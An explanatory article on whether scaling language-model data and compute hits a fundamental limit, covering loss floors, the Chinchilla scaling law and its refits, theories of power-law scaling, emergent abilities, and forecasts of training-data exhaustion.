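# Whether Scaling Data and Compute Reaches a Fundamental Limit

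## What does it mean to say that scaling has a limit?

Scaling means improving an AI system by making it larger, training it on more data or using more computing power, while keeping the method broadly the same. It accounts for much of the progress since 2019 in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers expect scaling to give AI the full range of human intellectual abilities, while others hold that no amount of scaling will produce certain abilities.

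This dispute is partly about facts and partly about words. People use "limit" for at least four different claims, and they also disagree on what counts as "scaling".

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

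Performance at this stage is measured by the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for certainty. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens of a text it has not seen before. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

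A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training shapes how it uses that skill, and the most important form of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Running the finished model also takes computing power, and developers can let it write out a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before it answers. Pachocki notes that this drastically raises ability without changing the loss.

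A developer can scale five things: parameters, training data, compute (the amount of calculation) for pretraining, compute for reinforcement learning, and inference compute, which the model uses to answer. For years, most of the growth was in the first three. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before, rising from 4 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) for GPT-2 to 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, according to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought. Since then, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

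### Four meanings of "limit"

In one sense, scaling has a limit because a model's loss cannot fall below a certain floor. If a text is a record of fair coin tosses, even the best possible model, of any size, can only give each outcome a probability of one half, so its loss never drops below 0.69. Ordinary prose and code are also partly unpredictable, so they have a floor too, called the irreducible loss. Nobody knows where it lies, and Pachocki lists the "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of using loss as a measure. A floor under the loss is not itself a limit on ability. A model at the floor would have extracted everything predictable from its text, which could be a great deal if mathematicians and engineers wrote it. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss near the floor to accompany larger leaps in intelligence. Both this view and the opposite one, that abilities level off when the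 loss does, are conjectures.

A supply limit comes from outside the model, when data, chips, energy or money run short. Text is the usual example. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) observe that nobody is producing a second internet and that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by filtering it. Text written by models might fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this. Running out of data would limit progress only if more data would have improved the models.

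Under diminishing returns, progress can continue, but each improvement takes more compute than the last. In the 2020 OpenAI experiments that made scaling laws famous, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute, as Ord calculates in the Forethought essay. Ord finds this very inefficient, but explains that companies paid for it anyway because they had a lot of room to spend more and the eventual reward might justify the expense. The phrase is also used in a second, confusing way. A scaling law, the fitted formula that relates loss to size, data and compute, already includes diminishing returns, so finding them is not news. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on the website of the independent writer Gwern, points out that people who announce them really mean that results were worse than the law predicted.

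The strongest claim is that scaling has a limit in kind, meaning that the method would lack some ability at any amount of data and compute. For example, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptical essay written after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The popular remark that climbing taller trees will not get you to the moon makes the same kind of claim by analogy.

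### Why a failure today does not establish a limit in kind

Written out in full, a limit in kind for a method M is the following claim:

> There is an ability A that systems produced by method M lack, no matter how much data and compute are used.

A test of an existing model supports the much weaker claim that M yields a system without A at one particular amount of data and compute. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found, in heise online's account, that systems which excel in complex settings still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects. That finding covers the systems its experts examined. Extending it to every amount of data and compute requires a reason that also applies to models nobody has built yet. A mathematical proof would be enough, as would a mechanism that explains why more data could not help. Someone who simply assumes that the failure will persist is assuming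 what they need to show.

OpenAI's staff posed open problems in mathematics to their models for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started only after they upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. An observer who had inferred a limit in kind from the earlier failures would have been wrong within months. The episode does not prove that added compute made the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter commentary on Pachocki's post, accepts the account but questions whether the lower loss caused the jump, since much else about the models was improving at the same time.

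A subtler mistake is to conclude that all models lack the same ability because each model lacks some ability. Even if critics can correctly find a new failure in each model, at every amount of data and compute, there may be no single ability that all the models lack. Similarly, someone who counts upwards always has numbers left to count, but would eventually reach any given number.

The same logic makes the optimists' position hard to prove. Denying any limit in kind means claiming that enough data and compute would produce every ability, and past successes cover only some abilities. If an ability would require more compute than anyone could ever supply, scaling could produce it in principle but never will in practice, so the limit that matters is the supply of compute.

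### "Scaling alone" and scaling with new methods

The discussion so far has not specified what method M includes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was virtually no chance of scaling alone leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Their claim depends largely on what counts as scaling "alone".

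On a narrow reading, M is the recipe for GPT-4, and scaling means adding more parameters, text and pretraining compute. A broader reading includes reinforcement learning and inference compute. The broadest allows any new technique, as long as developers keep adding compute. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much the choice of reading matters. They give the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models alongside the models' scores on a general index of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* as follows.

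| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of the narrow reading. According to Ord, OpenAI trained it with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Its loss fell, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

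Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether scaling was running into a limit. One concludes that it was, and that a new method kept progress going. The other replies that reinforcement learning and long chains of thought also use compute, so scaling continued with different inputs. They may agree about what every model can do, and even about what the next one will do. They disagree about what counts as a new method rather than more scaling, and no experiment will settle that. A reasonable convention is to call the introduction of reinforcement learning a change of method, and to call any later increase in the compute used for it scaling.

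Even that convention is hard to apply in detail, because it is unclear whether cleaner data counts as more data or as a new method. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4 used, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models. They think new designs were valuable mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones do not, because the numerical updates blow up or vanish, or memory runs out. If they are right, a developer who had kept to the 2019 recipe could not have scaled it very far, and every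 large model since is a product of both scaling and new methods.

One also cannot subtract the contribution of the new methods afterwards, because its size may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. There is no single way to divide the improvement at the larger size between the method and the scale, which is a good reason to ask anyone who asserts a limit what they are holding fixed.

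### Ord's distinction: the law, the compute and the payoff

Ord distinguishes three things that people may have in mind when they say scaling has "slowed": the scaling law, which is the measured relation between a model's inputs and its loss; the yearly growth in the compute that developers use to pretrain their leading models; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. In early 2026, Ord thought that the law might well hold without any deviation, but that yearly growth had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold and each tenfold increase was less useful than before. A developer's models could therefore follow the law exactly without becoming much more useful to customers.

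In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord uses "compute scaling" to mean adding more processors to get more useful abilities. Ord expected its contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027. Ord also allowed that there may be new things to scale, in which case the long-run trend would be a stack of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the last one flattens.

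The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast afterwards, by about 0.156 a year. Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of measurement.

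If the acceleration is real, the slump in pretraining is over at OpenAI. But the chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether adding processors helps more than Ord thought. A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, would help answer that. Pachocki credits long-term research together with investment in compute, and gives automation a smaller part. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's report on Kaplan's post. That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, yet these models are far more capable, which is some evidence for the role of research.

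### The main camps

Two essays are the standard historical statements of the case for scale. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation are ultimately the most effective. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, went further after the release of GPT-3 and took seriously the idea that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at sufficient scale. Sutton's argument concerns search and learning in general, so one can accept it and still doubt that scaling language models will lead to AGI. The best-known critics of scaling include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor. They doubt that scaling will lead to AGI but leave open that some other method might. Ord fits neither group neatly, since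 one can expect diminishing returns from the present forms of scaling without believing in a limit in kind.

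## What do scaling laws say about a limit?

The best-known scaling law has a limit written into it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs at the AI laboratory DeepMind. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model that the group then trained to test it:

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

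- E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have if it knew the true probability of every possible next token. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy (inherent unpredictability) of natural text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

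As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact relation, in which any model's loss equals the entropy of the text plus the average gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). That gap can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below the entropy. This proves that a floor exists, but its height and the power-law shape of the approach to it are empirical questions.

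### What the formula was for

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling work implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a large range of tests. According to the formula, limited data added about 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size added only 0.05, whereas the figures for Chinchilla were 0.16 and 0.08.

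The formula dates from 2022 and is still probably the one researchers fit most often, although later work has corrected its constants and proposed changes to its form. It adds two shrinking terms, which assumes that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Skaling* and found that increasing parameters and text together lowers the loss by more than their separate effects add up to. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. On their own grid of 134 runs, this cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.17% to 0.70%, but it brought no real improvement on the original Chinchilla data.

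### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies these constants to Chinchilla, then to models with 10 and 100 times as many parameters (N) and tokens (D). Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so each row takes 100 times as much compute as the one above.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Removable loss | Total loss |
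|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

The first step lowers the total loss by 6.3% and the next by 3.4%, though each removes half of the loss that could still be removed. The first step raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token from 14.4% to 16.3%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only 18.5%.

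Scaling can look nearly exhausted or still strong, depending on whether one quotes the total or the removable part. This choice matters less than the value of E, which makes up 87% of Chinchilla's loss in this example. If the true value of E were 1.5, the room for improvement would be almost twice as large.

The figure of 1.69 also applies only to one kind of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. OpenAI reported a much lower loss, about 0.76, on its own code, but this doesn't contradict the formula because code is much more predictable than prose. Splitting text into tokens differently also changes the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

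### Why nobody knows where the floor is

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. Their refit gave E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original paper's lead authors has since explained that much of the discrepancy arose because the original fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

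The difference of 0.13 is large enough to change which losses are reachable. In the table, the original constants give a loss of 1.814 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and ten times its data, which takes a hundred times the compute. The replication puts the floor at 1.817, so under its fit no amount of scaling would reach that loss. For Chinchilla itself, the two fits differ by only about 0.04.

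This is because all the runs lie well above the floor. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, well within the range of the original experiments, the published formula gives a loss of 2.58, of which 0.89 is removable. To estimate E from such runs, researchers have to extend the curve far beyond its last point. A curve that drops quickly towards a high floor can be almost identical, over the measured range, to one that drops slowly towards a low floor.

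Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the resulting curves at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits both within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

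All of this assumes the formula is correct. So does the replication's standard error of 0.03, which therefore leaves out what may be the largest source of uncertainty. When Videau and colleagues fitted both the Chinchilla formula and their revised version to the same runs, the revised version gave a much lower estimate of the floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 117 models trained on program code, using a more flexible formula called the Farseer law.

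| Training runs | Floor with the Chinchilla formula | Floor with the alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid (Videau and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid (Videau and colleagues) | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Code models (Luo and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.0000008 |

The floors in different rows aren't comparable, since the runs used different texts. Within each row, the alternative formula fits the runs better, but Videau and colleagues warn against treating their near-zero estimate as evidence that there is no floor. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

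Luo and colleagues take the possibility of a floor near zero more seriously. They point out that a passage of 4,095 tokens will almost never occur twice in a training set, so only one token follows it there. This shows that a large enough model could memorise its training text, but it seems mistaken as an argument about predicting new text. The writer of a new text could still have continued it in several ways, and E measures that uncertainty.

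One could also try to measure the entropy of language directly, as Claude Shannon did around 1950. But according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), such estimates converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer, and it remains open whether their trends would continue.

One can establish an upper bound on the floor, because the floor can't be higher than a loss some model has already achieved. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.638 bits per byte for the best of its reference models, Kimi-K2-Base, and extrapolates to a floor of 0.593. Measuring loss per byte allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. If the extrapolation were right, the best public models would be within about 7% of the floor on that text. However, the paper treats its estimate as an assumption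 and repeats its calculations with the floor set at 0.638.

### Is a floor in the loss a ceiling on ability?

In the post for OpenAI, Pachocki expects loss to appear to improve more slowly near its unknown floor, while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. Pachocki doesn't argue for the larger leaps, but there is a reasonable case for them. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and a model learns to do it, raising the probability it gives the correct token from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00045. The first step in the worked example lowered the loss by 0.123, which is enough for about 270 such skills. A late, small improvement in loss could therefore reflect a lot of new ability, particularly if the model has already learned the easy patterns. It could equally come from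 slightly better guesses about layout or variable names, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

A model trained to predict human writing isn't necessarily limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An ideal predictor would need abilities that no author of the text had. For example, someone writing a large number followed by its two prime factors could have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads the number first has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Similarly, the author of a laboratory report saw how the experiment turned out, but a model that has read only the methods section has to work out the result.

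Training may not produce those abilities, because a real model, unlike the ideal predictor, has limited time to calculate. Learning to factorise also reduces the loss very little, because such pages are rare. If every model in an experiment is too small to make any progress on a hard kind of prediction, the loss from it stays constant across all the runs, and the fit counts that loss as irreducible. The estimate of E may therefore include loss that larger models could learn to reduce.

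On some tasks, the loss floor does limit performance. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers work in which the right answer depends partly on someone's subjective judgement. If a firm's quality standard requires predictions more accurate than that subjectivity allows, no amount of scaling or added context will meet it, and the paper recommends taking the subjective part out of the automated task. This limit isn't specific to scaling, because no human expert or AI of any kind can know what the available information doesn't determine. It also matters only where success requires guessing one particular answer. A mathematician can prove a theorem in any valid way, so being unable to predict which proof they will choose doesn't make the theorem harder to prove.

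Ability can also grow while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's reasoning models are one example, and Anthropic's Sonnet models are another. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Even a model whose loss had reached the floor could presumably improve this way. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

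### The dispute over sudden abilities

Forecasting a model's overall strength is easier than forecasting its particular skills. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

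Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if the change is abrupt. They disagree about whether the abruptness is real. Sceptics attribute it to all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%.

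This explains how a sudden jump can arise from gradual improvement, but it doesn't show that every jump does, since reliability on a single step might also change abruptly. The distinction may not matter much to users, because a model that solves 0.1% of problems is useless for solving them, while one that solves 82% is useful. It matters more for arguments about limits. If the sceptics are right, a model that scores zero may still be improving steadily, and researchers could detect that progress by giving partial credit. If some skills appear all at once, there may be no early sign to look for.

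### Why does the loss follow a power law?

So far the power law is only an empirical pattern. Anyone extrapolating it would want to know why it holds and under what conditions it would stop holding. Researchers have proposed several explanations, two of which have been especially influential.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the geometry of the data. Text can be represented by a huge number of measurements, but these don't vary independently, so the data lie on something like a curved surface (a manifold) with a smaller number of dimensions, d. We can picture a model as dividing that surface into cells and making a straight-line approximation within each. With N parameters there are roughly N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width,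 and the loss grows with the square of the error. The removable loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), a power law with α ≈ 4/d. Ten times the parameters would cut the removable loss by a factor of about 2.2 if d is 12, but only about 1.3 if d is 40.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in artificial settings where they could vary d, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language, the relation is difficult to check using fitted exponents, because they are ambiguous in the same way as E. Fitted to the same runs from the Farseer grid, the Chinchilla formula implies a dimension of about 15, while the formula of Videau and colleagues implies about 30.

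On this account, the law would bend if the data had a different dimension at finer levels of detail. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their results, so that the smallest models gave different projections from the larger ones, though this could have other causes. The account also concerns accuracy only within the region that the data cover, so it gives no reason to expect the same improvement on problems unlike anything in the training text.

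A scaling curve can also bend because one resource far exceeds the other, which is easy to mistake for a limit. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the geometric theory and finds that the exponent changes in this case. When the model is fixed and data is abundant, the loss approaches the lowest value that model can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. A developer who kept adding text would see the loss plateau, but a larger model would lower it further.

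The other main explanation is about skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that knowledge comes in discrete skills, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. If the chance that a token requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills still loses out on all the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the removable loss follows a power law in N. A model may learn each skill suddenly, but thousands of skills learned at different times add up to a smooth loss curve. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent,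 though they call this finding tentative.

If the quanta account is right, the loss would keep falling predictably only as long as there were rarer skills left to learn and their frequencies followed the same pattern. No model, whatever its size, would learn a skill through pretraining if predicting the training text never required it. That would be a limit in kind for pretraining on that text, but a developer could remove it by adding data or tasks that require the skill. Other useful skills might appear in the text so rarely that learning them would take a model too large for anyone to build.

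Later work supports parts of this account and revises others. Michaud and colleagues assumed the power-law spread of skills, but *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives it from a percolation model, which describes how points join into clusters. The paper also suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so abilities would appear less suddenly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. If a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the quanta model predicts no power law between loss and model size, which conflicts with observation.

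*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory on the statistics of language rather than on surfaces or skills. It breaks the loss down by how much of the preceding text a model uses. A model that ignores the context can rely only on how common each token is, and each previous token it uses lowers the loss further. The theory assumes that as the context gets longer, the entropy of the next token falls as a power law towards a final value. A model's floor is then the average entropy over the contexts it can read, so if the assumption holds, a model with a longer context window has a lower floor. In that case, a loss that levelled off might reflect the length of the window, which developers can extend.

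## Will training data run out?

Under the Chinchilla law, a developer who wants to spend compute efficiently must enlarge the training set along with the model, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the text. People do not write at anything like that pace. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. The worry about data starts from this mismatch:

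1. Pretraining improves models only as long as developers can keep adding text.
2. The stock of human-written text is finite and grows slowly.
3. Training sets grow much faster, so within some years a single training set will contain the whole stock.
4. From then on, pretraining will stop improving models.

Researchers can estimate how much human-written text exists and how quickly training uses it. The argument that data will run out is weakest in its first premise, that scaling requires new human text, because something else might work as well.

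### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the standard forecast. It predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The same group, mostly at Epoch AI, revised the paper in 2024.

The revised version starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues then assume that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use and that repeated training can increase the effective amount up to fivefold, which gives them an effective stock of around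 300 trillion tokens.

"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) reports that the training sets of notable language models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010, with the largest at 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would become about 330 trillion in four years, so demand would reach the available stock of text around 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Training a model efficiently on the whole stock would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 2,500 times as much as GPT-4.

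The 2022 forecast predicted demand correctly, since training sets passed 10 trillion tokens by 2024, but it underestimated the stock of usable text. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could be trained on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

The date also depends on how developers train their models. Developers often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is efficient. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, but only until 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Patel and Han write that leading models are now overtrained by up to 100 times, so some developers may already have used up the stock as Villalobos and colleagues define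 it. Outsiders can't check, because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their training sets.

Pretraining has not stalled. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and the curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic also slopes downwards. However, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. OpenAI's curve is strong evidence against a general halt, but we can't tell from it whether other kinds of text are getting scarce, because the company measures its loss on code, which models can produce and check for themselves.

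Training data is clearly scarce for some languages. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets.

### More data at a higher price

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is always more training data, but that it costs more and more to get, especially now that copyright holders want payment and the public may object. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask when data will run out. They also warn that promising sources can be smaller than they look. YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video, but so much of it is music, still images or game footage that they expect its speech to yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

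Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms may hold as much text as the highest estimates for the searchable web, but using them would gravely violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. In practice, companies have bought smaller amounts of text, for instance through the deals with Reddit that PBS described.

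This seems a better description than data running out completely. On this view, the forecast date is when the cheap text is used up and data becomes a serious expense, which is a case of diminishing returns.

### Is data the fossil fuel of AI?

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known warning about running out of training data. He predicted that "pre-training as we know it" would end, because computers keep improving while "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said the field had "hit peak data", as transcribed by CEOInterviews in *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He still thought that existing data could take AI further, according to a news report reposted by Low (2024).

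The comparison to oil is accurate in several ways. Like an oil field, the internet built up before anyone planned to use it this way, and nobody can replenish it as fast as it is used. Developers took the cheapest data first. Estimates of the usable supply also depend on technique. Better drilling turns useless rock into a reserve, and better filtering similarly made more web text usable.

But training on a text doesn't use it up the way burning uses up oil. The Decoder's report on the talk points out that data can be copied and suggests that Sutskever was more concerned with how much knowledge a model can extract from it. A developer can train on the same amount of text every year indefinitely, so a data shortage limits growth but doesn't reduce existing abilities. Another difference from oil is that language models produce text themselves, though it remains to be seen how useful that text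 is for training.

Under the Chinchilla formula, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, limiting training data to 300 trillion tokens would add only 0.036 to the loss, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Developers could still reduce the rest of the removable loss by making models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring gains equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. These figures are rough because they extend the formula to about 200 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. They also assume that a very large model can learn from limited text without simply memorising it.

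### Training on the same text again

One pass through a training set is called an epoch. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains their main idea, which is that the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially:

> D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

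U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. The constant R* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four epochs are as useful as 3.7U tokens of fresh text, forty epochs are as useful as 14.9U, and D′ can never exceed 16U.

Kim and colleagues found that repeating data can make a model worse, whereas under this formula repetition can only stop helping. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as the models could use. A model with 300 million parameters improved for a number of epochs and then got worse on new text, because it was memorising its training set (overfitting). Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's group had also seen such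 runs but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. The loss now fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.34, and further tuning lowered it to 3.27. They estimated that, even with unlimited compute, the ordinary training method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the results of using both larger models and more of them.

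In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by training models of 23 to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter, so developers who overtrain can reuse their data more. With 500 million unique tokens, the best result they predicted came from a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs, and any more compute made the loss worse. Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a different one would raise this limit.

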